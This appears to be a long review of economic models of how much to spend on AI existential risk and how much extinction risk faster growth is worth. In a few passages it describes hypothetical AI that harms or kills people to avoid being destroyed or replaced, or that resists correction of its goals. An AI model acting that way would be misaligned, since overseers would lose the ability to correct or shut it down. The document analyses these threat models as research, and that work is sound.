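In an exponential function, each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk. If spending a year's GDP removes half of that risk, the first $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, removes only 0.22% of it, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9989%. Someone who agrees that a year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk has probably not thought about what the first $100 billion would do, and might well reject the 0.22% figure on seeing it.

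If the risk removed instead rises with the square root of total spending, a hundredth of the money removes a tenth as much risk. Spending one year's GDP still removes half of the mitigable risk, but the first $100 billion now removes 2.8%, about thirteen times as much as before. The first dollars remove so much risk per dollar that some spending is always worthwhile.

| Extinction risk with no spending | Exponential, as printed | Exponential, ten years' cost | Square root, ten years' cost |
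|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.002% of GDP a year |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 0.23% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

At a risk of 1%, the square-root function justifies spending about $70 billion a year in the United States, while the exponential one justifies spending nothing, although both give the same answer for a full year's GDP. At a risk of 10%, the two nearly agree. The shape of the function matters most for people who think the risk is small, whom Jones's argument is meant to persuade.

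The rough estimate of 0.18% is positive for a similar reason. It assumes that a 1% increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, so doubling even a tiny budget would cut a 1% risk to about 0.993%.

Early spending may have high returns, since a sensible funder would pay for the most promising work first. But returns could also start low. If a dangerous AI system needs only one way around its safeguards, closing half of the gaps may achieve very little. Early work would then be worthwhile only if enough later work followed, and society might have to choose between spending a great deal and spending nothing. No evidence about AI settles whether returns start high or low.

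### What a dollar of safety spending achieves

Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model deceive its users less often, but not how much this lowers the chance of human extinction, because there is no record of such events to compare. Every estimate of effectiveness in this literature is either an assumption or taken from a different danger.

These numbers can still be compared. The table shows how many percentage points of risk $10 billion removes.

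| Source of the estimate | Risk removed per $10 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first dollars | 0.0001 points |
| Needed to break even, with Jones's value of life | 0.0004 points |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, on average | 0.0025 points |
| American asteroid defence, from Chevalier's estimate | 0.004 points |

The figures measure somewhat different things. Shulman and Thornley's figure is an assumption, and it covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The asteroid figure is partly a guess, but a successful test supports it. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

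Jones's figure is by far the lowest in the table, though "half the mitigable risk" sounds generous. If the first $10 billion of AI safety work were even a tenth as effective as asteroid defence, it would about break even. The corrected model is therefore poor evidence that a modest safety budget would be wasted, but much better evidence that Jones hasn't shown that hundreds of billions a year is worth spending at a 1% risk.

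In his October 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) said his simple calculation from the value of a life is incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending would be, but maintained that the intuition behind it is correct. He doesn't say what the money would buy. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, supposes that it would pay for leading computer scientists, for lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties, and for a lot of computing power.

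Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts two question marks over the 0.01 in Jones's rough estimate. He also doubts that safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the danger affect how companies develop AI. A rule that forces a company to test a model for six months costs little in salaries but may cost a lot in delayed products. Jones's model leaves out the cost of delay because it takes income as given. Safety work that makes AI more reliable could instead raise income, which would offset part of its cost.

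For scale, Lashkari puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2%. Jones's minimum would therefore roughly equal all American investment in AI.

Spending might also increase the danger. A pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), summarised Jones's paper for readers who mostly favour more safety spending. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) One commenter on the post asked how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy. The commenter wrote that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than spending nothing. If there were a 30% chance that a project raised the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, its expected benefit would be only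 40% of what it would be if the project were certain to work.

Another commenter compared AI safety with charities that save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. At Jones's baseline, the first dollars of safety spending save American lives at about $25 million each. Counting everybody on Earth lowers this to about $1 million, which is still 200 times what the charities spend. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the official value of a life. That seems right for governments. A government that pays up to $10 million to save a life on the roads can't reject AI safety spending on the grounds that malaria charities save lives for less, though a donor could.

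### Spending to find out

When nobody knows whether spending works, part of its value is that people may find out. Suppose a $100 billion programme has a one-in-four chance of producing $300 billion worth of safety and otherwise produces nothing. On average it returns 75 cents on the dollar, so society should turn it down. But if a $10 billion trial could show in advance whether the programme would work, the trial would be worth paying for, because it would give society a one-in-four chance of gaining $200 billion from the programme, which is worth $50 billion on average.

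Jones's model can't include a trial of safety spending, because society chooses its budget once. Lashkari suggests a model in which society makes decisions and receives information over time. The argument for a trial depends on getting a clear result before the danger arrives. If safety techniques work on today's models but fail on much more capable ones, a successful trial could be misleading.

Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, the dislike of odds that nobody can state with confidence. In its strictest form, it means judging each option by its worst plausible outcome. People who followed this rule would spend nothing on safety, even though the worst plausible risk is high, because it is also plausible that safety spending achieves nothing. In that case, every dollar spent makes the worst outcome slightly worse. This suggests that the rule is too strict to be useful here.

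### Chevalier's objections

In her published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier writes that it "seems incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly against AI risk, but she criticizes his benchmarks. Besides her estimate that asteroid spending implies a life is worth only $750,000, she argues that the benchmarks involve protection that buyers can largely keep for themselves. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly lowered their own risk, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first, whereas a country that makes AI safer protects everyone.

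An American who avoids a 1% risk of death gains just as much if a Belgian avoids it too, so safety that also protects other countries is no less valuable to the country that pays for it. Chevalier's point is about what governments will actually do, and her evidence is discouraging. She estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States and that other countries spend almost nothing.

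She also fears that other countries might react to American safety measures by taking more risks. If the United States restricted its own AI companies, a poorer country with more to gain from rapid growth might develop AI faster. If such reactions cancelled half of the risk reduction, each dollar would achieve half as much, and the baseline risk needed to justify spending would double. Asteroid defense doesn't have this problem, because no country gains from making an impact more likely. Money spent on research that every company can use is less likely to be undermined by other countries' reactions than money spent on restricting some companies.

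### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans is blunter about whether spending works. Writing after the conference where Jones presented the paper, he argued that the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable.

If he is right about the remedy, the cost of safety is mainly lost growth, which Jones's model doesn't measure. But the fact that companies don't slow down is weak evidence that slowing down isn't worthwhile for society. As Jones points out, companies receive much of the profit from going faster and bear very little of the risk. Research may also make slowing down less necessary, or show more precisely when it is necessary.

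Gans also questions the danger. In the scenario he considers, a superintelligent AI kills people because it fears they will destroy it. He argues that people have no reason to destroy something they find extremely valuable, so the AI would have a motive to kill them only if it had stopped being useful to them.

That is a real gap in the economic literature. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise complains that work such as Jones's takes it for granted that a misaligned AI would do harm, without asking what incentives it would have. (An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve.)

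But Gans's argument covers only part of the danger. People may value AI in general and still replace a particular system with a better one, so they could be a threat to that system. A system might also harm people because they stood in the way of some other aim, even if they posed no threat to it. And the argument doesn't cover people who use AI to design a virus, one of the two dangers Jones describes. Gans agrees that this kind of misuse deserves more attention and expects it to come before superintelligence.

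Someone who accepts Gans's reasoning about superintelligence should use a lower baseline risk. In Jones's exponential model, lowering it from 5% to 2% would cut the corrected budget from 8.3% of GDP to zero. With the square-root function, the budget would fall from 4.8% to 0.9%, and the remaining money would presumably go towards preventing misuse.

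## Growth models that trade extinction risk against faster growth

Jones's safety budget takes the growth from AI as given, so it leaves open how much extinction risk that growth is worth. Jones (2024) addresses this question in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of his 2023 working paper.

### When to stop

In the working paper, Jones first imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". Society can stop at any time and keep the consumption it has reached. It should carry on as long as

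v(c) < g/δ

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, so that g/δ is 10. The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. It is 6 for the average American today and rises as people get richer. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the value of a year of life, v(c), rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. This takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and it reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. Society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and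 a half years, at a risk of 2%.

The yearly risk is a made-up number, and doubling it from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ to 5. A year of American life is already worth more than that, so even with log utility, the answer for Americans changes from 40 years to never starting.

Poorer people would accept more risk. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption. She would accept the 2% yearly risk for more than five years, for a total risk of about 10%. But she and the American face the same extinction risk, so they can't each have the level they prefer.

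### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, all the risk comes when society adopts AI. If people survive, consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting, using a mortality rate of 1% a year and discounting by another 1%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
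| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second row shows why the cutoffs fall so steeply. With γ at 2, welfare is 6 a year today and can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth without AI brings average welfare over the discounted future to 6.5. Growth of 10% raises that average to 6.83, and even infinite consumption from the first day would raise it to 7. Adopting AI for faster growth therefore risks all of this welfare to gain 0.33, or 4.9% of 6.83.

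Utility has no upper limit when γ is 1 (log utility) or lower, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which he says is consistent with many economists' preference for values of γ above 1.

Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk because their value isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. Jones supposes that AI cures enough diseases to halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 3, the acceptable risk then rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Almost all of the increase comes from the extra years of life, since the acceptable risk would still be about 25% if AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%.

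Discounting the future less can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case with infinite consumption and γ at 2, Jones lowers his discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. The rate can be negative because it is net of the birth rate. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a longer future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because many more people enjoy the longer lives. The 91% figure is partly due to the population growing at a faster rate forever. In another of Jones's examples, doubling life expectancy only doubles the population once, and the acceptable risk without discounting is up to 50%.

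All these cutoffs compare AI now with no AI ever. Jones mentions that it may be better to delay AI until the risk is lower, but he doesn't model a delay. His values can be used to model one. Suppose γ is 2 and waiting ten years would make AI completely safe. Society should then wait if the risk today is above 1.6%, or above 5.8% if AI would halve mortality, compared with cutoffs of 4.9% and 29% in the table. If waiting only halved the risk, the cutoff with the medical benefits would be about 10%. So people who expect AI to double their lifespan should accept a 20% risk today if the alternative is never having AI, but not if waiting ten years would halve the risk.

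### Why growth might make the world safer

Jones assumes that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. If it instead faced a 0.1% risk each year, and AI eliminated that risk, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume the world already faces existential risk. They argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely, even when new technology is itself dangerous.

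Their basic argument is that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of extinction by shortening the time humanity spends in danger. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years, with a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, before it reaches safety. The total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is 4.9%. Halting progress in the middle of the stage is the worst choice, because the 0.1% annual risk would then continue until humanity went extinct. If there is no safe stage to reach, extinction is eventually certain however fast technology advances.

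*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in an earlier version of the model by Aschenbrenner alone. Faster growth raises the risk each year but shortens the dangerous period.

Someone still has to explain why a safe stage should lie ahead at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer societies will pay for it. In their main model, the hazard rate, the chance of extinction per year, is

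δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by spending money or by forgoing dangerous production methods. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale.

In their numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people go on consuming everything they can. Consuming only half of what is possible cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its old level of consumption is consuming half of what is possible, so its hazard halves overall. Holding consumption steady while technology improves lowers the hazard whenever β is larger than α. If it isn't, people can avoid extinction only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

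How much consumption people want to give up for safety depends on γ, which is 1.5 in the example. When consumption quadruples, giving up 1% of it lowers welfare half as much as before. The value of surviving barely changes, because welfare has a ceiling, so it is worth buying safety until the hazard is half as high.

In the long run, with technology advancing by 2% a year, the share of potential output that society consumes, x, shrinks by 1.2% a year, so nearly all potential output eventually goes to safety. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year.

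The hazard rises at first, while people are poor and adopt every new technology as it arrives, and falls once they are richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in which pollution first rises with income and then falls.

Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), giving up 1% of consumption lowers utility by the same amount however rich people are, so they never spend enough on safety. The hazard still falls, but so slowly that the yearly risks add up to certain extinction. Log utility is also the preference that leads people to accept a 1-in-3 gamble in Jones's model.

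Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that starts in 1949, when they take the nuclear danger to begin. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. If technology jumps ten years ahead, the chance of survival rises by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of danger.

They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 25 years isn't a forecast. In the simulation, the best policy is to spend nothing on safety today because, as with Jones's exponential function, the first dollars don't remove enough risk to be worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the first dollars were extremely effective, it would be best to spend something from the start, and the long-run results would stay the same.

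### Faster growth and faster AI

This is a case for building AI as fast as possible only if AI would speed up everything that affects the danger, including safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Speeding up technology enough then lowers the chance of survival to zero. Treaties and new regulators may well develop this way.

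For faster growth to reduce the risk of extinction, the danger also has to build up with time. If it comes from each new invention instead, growing faster doesn't help. A hundred inventions that each carry a 0.1% chance of extinction add up to a 9.5% risk whether they take a century or a decade. Faster growth increases the risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another. Much of the worry about AI is about training a system that turns out to be more capable than its makers can control, which looks more like a risk from a particular invention than one that builds up with time.

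In the simulation, skipping ten years of danger raises the chance of survival by about 1.1% in relative terms. Someone who cared only about survival would therefore reject an AI that brought progress forward by ten years if it had more than a 1.1% chance of killing everyone at the start. They would accept a risk of up to 35% from an AI that ended all later danger. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would end other dangers or add to them, which the growth model can't determine.

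Finally, the model has a planner who sets safety spending for all of humanity. The planner needn't care much about the distant future, since the curve appears at any discount rate. But there is no such planner when nations and companies leave safety to each other, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", and that below that rate, faster growth involves no trade-off between consumption and total risk.

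Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single AI company that faces both kinds of danger. Operating a powerful system is dangerous every month it runs, and each advance to a stronger system adds a separate danger. Slowing down adds months of exposure to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps only if people use the extra time for safety research and that research works.

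Gan uses judgment-based estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under these estimates, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Gan asks whether a regulator could cap that risk at about 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

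The final system is 57 times as dangerous as this cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the company's computing power, this takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

One plan is to do only safety research at first and then develop AI at the original pace. At the lowest research productivity that lets this plan meet both conditions, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of it are enough, and customers lose 4.1%. Society may therefore not have to give up much growth for safety, but this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

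### A planner who refuses almost any risk

Growiec and Prettner add the possibility that AI turns against people long after it takes over. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, four things determine the chance of doom: the chance p₁ that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, the chance p₂ that it then takes over, the chance p₃ that it is misaligned from the start, and the chance p₄ that nobody can correct its goals if they later prove wrong. Together they give

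p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the result is about 19%. A third of that comes from the second term, which covers delayed doom. For example, the AI might keep producing something that slowly poisons people and resist any attempt to change course.

The paper then calculates how much risk a planner who wants the best for humanity would accept. In the main case, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year.

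- The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. One sentence of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion agree on 0.28%.
- If the immediate risk is 0.003%, the planner accepts a chance of at most 1.2% that the AI's goals can't be corrected and everyone dies after 50 years.
- If extinction is certain, it has to be at least 196 years away.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts it.

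The last case is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model without the safety spending. An AI with fixed goals keeps making people richer but does nothing about the growing danger, and growth leads to safety only if whoever is in charge keeps paying for safety. In a simplified version where the yearly hazard is 0.001 times the logarithm of consumption, humanity lasts 177 years on average after the takeover if growth is 5%, and 72 years if growth is 30%.

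The 0.28% is far stricter than anything in Jones's table, even though Jones uses higher values for risk aversion. The difference comes from how the paper measures consumption. It assigns zero welfare, the same as death, to life at the bare minimum needed to survive, and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. The paper doesn't report C₀, but its tables fit a value of about 47,000.

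This looks like consumption of $47,000 per person per year, which would mean a person could survive on $1 a year. If survival costs about $1,000 a year, C₀ is 47. The table compares the two values of C₀ at 3% discounting and 30% growth. Growiec and Prettner don't report the results for 47 or the values of a year of life, but both follow from their formulas.

| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life, C₀ = 47,000 | Accepted risk, C₀ = 47,000 | Value of a year of life, C₀ = 47 | Accepted risk, C₀ = 47 |
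|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years' consumption | 45% | 4 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 12 | 9% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 46 | 1.2% |

With risk aversion at 1.5 and C₀ at 47,000, a year of life is worth 430 years of consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the figure in Jones's working paper, that is about $17 million. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six years of consumption. If C₀ is set to 16 to match that value, the planner accepts a risk of about 16%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends on a value of life about 70 times higher than Jones's, and it shouldn't count as an estimate of how safe AI has to be.

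The row for log utility may also matter because, as Growiec and Prettner point out, a few company heads and politicians may decide whether to deploy AI, and these people seem unusually willing to take risks. With risk aversion at 1, as in that row, even a well-meaning planner would accept a 45% chance of killing everyone.

### Paying 87.5% of consumption

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop it. They do this only for log utility, because with higher risk aversion the planner would give up almost everything. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

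The calculation is short. With log utility, a safe future has the same value as a constant welfare of ln C₀ + g/ρ in every year, where g is the growth rate under AI and ρ is the discount rate. With C₀ at 47,000, growth at 30% and a discount rate of 3%, this is 10.76 + 10, or 20.76. A 10% chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a tenth of that. If p is the risk, the share of consumption that people would keep is

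exp(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ)) = exp(−0.1 × 20.76) = 12.5%

and they would pay the other 87.5%. (The formula in the paper compares the risky future with a world without a takeover, but the published numbers fit a comparison with safe AI, as here.)

With C₀ at 47, the welfare term falls to 3.85 + 10, or 13.85. People would keep exp(−1.385), or 25%, and pay 75%. The paper doesn't include this recalculation either. The correction changes this result much less than it changed the 0.28%, because log utility depends only on the logarithm of C₀.

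| Growth under AI | Discount rate | Payment to remove a 10% risk, as published | With C₀ at 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 79% | 59% |
| 5% | 3% | 71% | 42% |
| 5% | 5% | 69% | 38% |
| 30% | 1% | 98% | 97% |
| 30% | 3% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 5% | 81% | 63% |

Faster growth and more patience both raise the payment, because people then have more to lose. The upper half of the table is for readers who doubt that AI will bring 30% growth. Even there, the payments are enormous compared with any government budget.

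Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less drastic than it sounds because these people live in an economy that grows by 30% a year. They start on an eighth of today's consumption, return to today's level after about seven years, and stay about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. On the same assumptions, postponing AI for about eight years, with ordinary growth in the meantime, would be an equally acceptable way to remove the 10% risk. Many people might accept that delay even if they would never agree to live on an eighth of their income.

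The paper's other well-known figure concerns much smaller risks, a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of delayed extinction after 50 years. Removing both is worth 24.9% of consumption a year when growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. The lowest value in the paper, with both rates at 5%, is about 12%, which is why Growiec and Prettner write that the planner would pay at least 10%. With C₀ at 47, the 24.9% and 12% figures fall to 18% and 5%. So "at least 10%" doesn't hold for every reasonable choice of parameters, although 5% of the world's consumption would still be trillions of dollars a year.

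Each of these payments is for removing the danger with certainty, which no one can currently do. With the same numbers that give 87.5%, a research programme with a 1-in-100 chance of eliminating the 10% risk would be worth 2.3% of consumption a year. That figure is a willingness to pay, not a budget, because the model doesn't estimate how much risk each dollar of research removes.

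## Whose lives are counted

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction a hundred years from now. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead by then, so almost all of that payment is for people who haven't been born. (The figure also assumes 30% annual growth, which would make those people about ten trillion times as rich as we are.) The person in Jones's safety model would pay nothing to prevent the same catastrophe, because she counts only her own remaining years.

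### Oneself and one's compatriots

Jones calls his baseline selfish because the value of surviving, V, covers only the welfare of the payer's own remaining life. A mother in this model pays to protect herself and gives no weight to her children.

The people in the model are selfish, but they set the budget together. It can therefore reflect the value of every life in the country without anyone being altruistic, as long as the government can tax everyone.

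### Foreigners

Jones values only American lives, which Impatient_Longtermist points out is standard in government cost-benefit analysis.

The United States has about 4% of the world's 8 billion people, so if AI threatened to kill everyone, a government that counted only Americans would ignore 96% of the deaths. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, the government would ignore only about three quarters of the dollar benefit of preventing those deaths, because Americans produce about a quarter of the world's output.

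The table shows how much the first dollar of safety spending is worth at Jones's baseline, with all ten years of cost counted.

| Whose lives count | Value of the first dollar |
|---|---|
| The payer's alone | about a billionth of a dollar |
| All Americans' | $0.42 |
| Everyone's, valued in proportion to income | $1.70 |
| Everyone's, at the American value | $10 |

On these numbers, the United States should spend nothing by itself. A country that produces 1% of world output has even less reason to spend, because its citizens get less than 2 cents' worth of safety from each dollar. Every government could correctly calculate that, for its own citizens, the best amount to spend is zero. But if all countries agreed to spend the same share of their income, the best share would be about 1.8%, or roughly $2 trillion a year.

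National budgets are also too small if the first dollars spent reduce risk much more than Jones assumes. With the square-root function from the earlier test of his model, the United States would spend about $70 billion a year in its own interest. Other countries would then have no reason to spend more, although the best budget for the world would be more than fifteen times as large.

Chevalier finds some hope in international cooperation on asteroid defence. The European spacecraft Hera, launched in 2024, is on its way to inspect the asteroid that NASA struck, and NASA has appointed American scientists to the mission. She describes efforts at cooperation on AI governance as "both nascent and controversial".

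### What foreign aid reveals

Governments already spend some money to save foreigners' lives, and an extension of Jones's model uses these aid budgets to infer how much people care about strangers. In this version, people divide their income among their own consumption, aid that saves particular lives abroad today, and AI safety, which slightly improves everyone's chance of survival.

If a country gives aid until one more dollar is only just worth giving, the cost of the last life it saves shows what it would pay to save a stranger. To be consistent, it should pay as much to save a stranger from AI, and AI threatens nearly 8 billion of them. The extension uses only the part of aid that is meant to save lives, and treats the result as a lower bound on people's concern for others. Adding this concern raises Jones's rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. (With ten years' cost counted,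 the same increase would take it from 0.18% to 0.4%.)

That increase requires a surprisingly high value for a foreign life. In the rough estimate, 340 million American lives at $10 million each are worth $3,400 trillion. If the whole increase comes from counting foreign lives, they have to be worth more than $4,000 trillion in total, or about $550,000 each. The best aid charities save a life for about $5,000. If each foreign life is valued at that price, all of them together are worth $38 trillion, and counting them raises the budget from 1.8% to 1.82%.

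Governments spend less carefully than the best charities, so they may pay much more for each life they save. But the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, according to preliminary OECD figures in *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on dividing up humanitarian aid. For the average cost to reach $550,000 per life saved, that money would have to save fewer than 320,000 people. Much of it pays for schools, roads and diplomatic goodwill, so the average cost per life saved is a poor guide to how much donors value a life. Wasteful aid would even make a country look more generous, since a programme that spent $500,000 per life saved would seem to show a hundred times as much concern as one that spent $5,000.

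The donors' 2025 total was also 23.1% lower in real terms than the year before. The fall seems more likely to be due to a change of government or a tight budget than to a sudden loss of sympathy. Yet the value of a stranger's life inferred from aid would have fallen too, because a smaller budget leaves cheaper ways of saving people unfunded. Many donors may also give a fixed sum to a good cause whether it saves ten people or a thousand, in which case no value per life could be inferred from their giving and multiplied by 8 billion.

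The extension gives governments that fund aid a good reason to count foreigners when they estimate the value of AI safety, but the 4% figure is not well supported.

For someone who cares about strangers as much as about herself, the extension reduces to paying for whatever saves the most lives per dollar. She would fund AI safety only if it saved at least as many lives per dollar as alternatives such as malaria nets. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post about this choice, calculated that a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves 7,000 living people on average, and that charities could save as many for $30 million. To match that, $10 billion of safety work would have to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, roughly 80 times the cut that would make it worthwhile for the American government. The commenter thought $30 million of safety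 work would probably reduce the risk by far more than one in a million, but another reader found this "non-obvious".

Caring about foreigners makes AI safety more valuable, but it also means considering cheaper ways to save lives. Caring about future people favours AI safety more clearly, because preventing extinction also protects everyone who would be born later.

### One future generation

In Jones's baseline, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Lashkari asks whether the two are equally bad. Chevalier suggests that the public may see extinction as less bad than the sum of those deaths, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad at all.

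Jones allows for a further loss by adding a term to the value of survival, which becomes V + W_F, where

W_F = N_F × V_F

N_F is the number of future people who count, as a multiple of the present population, and V_F is the average value of their lives. Jones sets N_F to 1, for one future generation the size of the present one. He sets V_F to twice V, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. He considers this conservative, since future people may be richer and live longer. Counting them triples the value of survival, from V to V + 2V.

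Tripling it in the equation for the best budget gives

exp(6.93s) = 12.7 × (1 − s)²

Solving the equation gives 27.4% of GDP, up from 15.8%, but Jones reports 29.5%. He seems to have doubled the 180 years of consumption that a 40-year-old's life is worth today, rather than the 135 it will be worth when the danger arrives in ten years. Doubling 180 and adding 135 gives 495, which is 3.67 times 135, and the equation then gives 29.5%. Using 180 is reasonable because the ten-year wait doesn't shorten the life of someone who hasn't been born.

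The larger budget lowers the remaining extinction risk from 0.67% to 0.56%. In Jones's simulations, counting one future generation raises the average budget from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP and reduces the share of draws in which spending nothing is best from 33% to 15%. If ten years' cost is counted, the 29.5% figure falls to about 4.9%.

### A much larger future

If humanity kept its present size for another million years and people lived to 80, N_F, the number of future generations, would be 12,500. With that many, the present generation hardly affects the answer. Counting ten future generations raises Jones's budget to 49% of GDP, or 27% when ten years of costs are included. Counting a thousand raises it to 83%, or 68% with those costs included. With ten years of costs included, going from ten generations to a thousand takes another 42% of GDP every year for a decade and lowers the risk of extinction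 by only 0.07 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley rested their case on what citizens would pay for their own sake because counting future generations can demand sacrifices like this.

Discounting greatly reduces the weight of future lives. If a population stays the same size and everyone lives to 80, births replace an eightieth of it each year. If each birth counts for 1% less with every year that passes, all births after the danger ends add up to 1.25 generations. Jones's single generation is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, because it could represent everyone who will ever be born, discounted at 1.25% a year.

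| Yearly discount rate on future lives | Future generations that count | Best budget in Jones's equation | With ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.36 | 23% of GDP | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.83 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.25 | 31% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 125 | 70% | 51% |

The top two rates are the ones the British Treasury uses for money and for effects on life and health. The objection to using them here is that they were made for roads and hospitals. Even at 1%, a life that begins in 500 years counts for less than a hundredth of one that begins today. It is hard to see why being born later should make someone else's life matter less, even if people may be impatient about their own pleasures. A better reason to discount future lives is that something other than AI may end humanity before they begin.

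The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed in the podcast *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, is known for arguing that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity then survives four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. Protecting humanity from AI secures an enormous future only if the other dangers are small or will become small.

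The danger might not last. Jones borrows the phrase "time of perils" for a dangerous period that ends, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the danger eventually fades because richer societies pay for more safety. A person can be unsure of this and still have reason to count many future generations. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a later risk of 1% a year and a 10% chance to 0.01% a year should count 13.6 future generations on average. But nearly all of those generations come from the 10% chance, and nobody has good evidence for a number like that.

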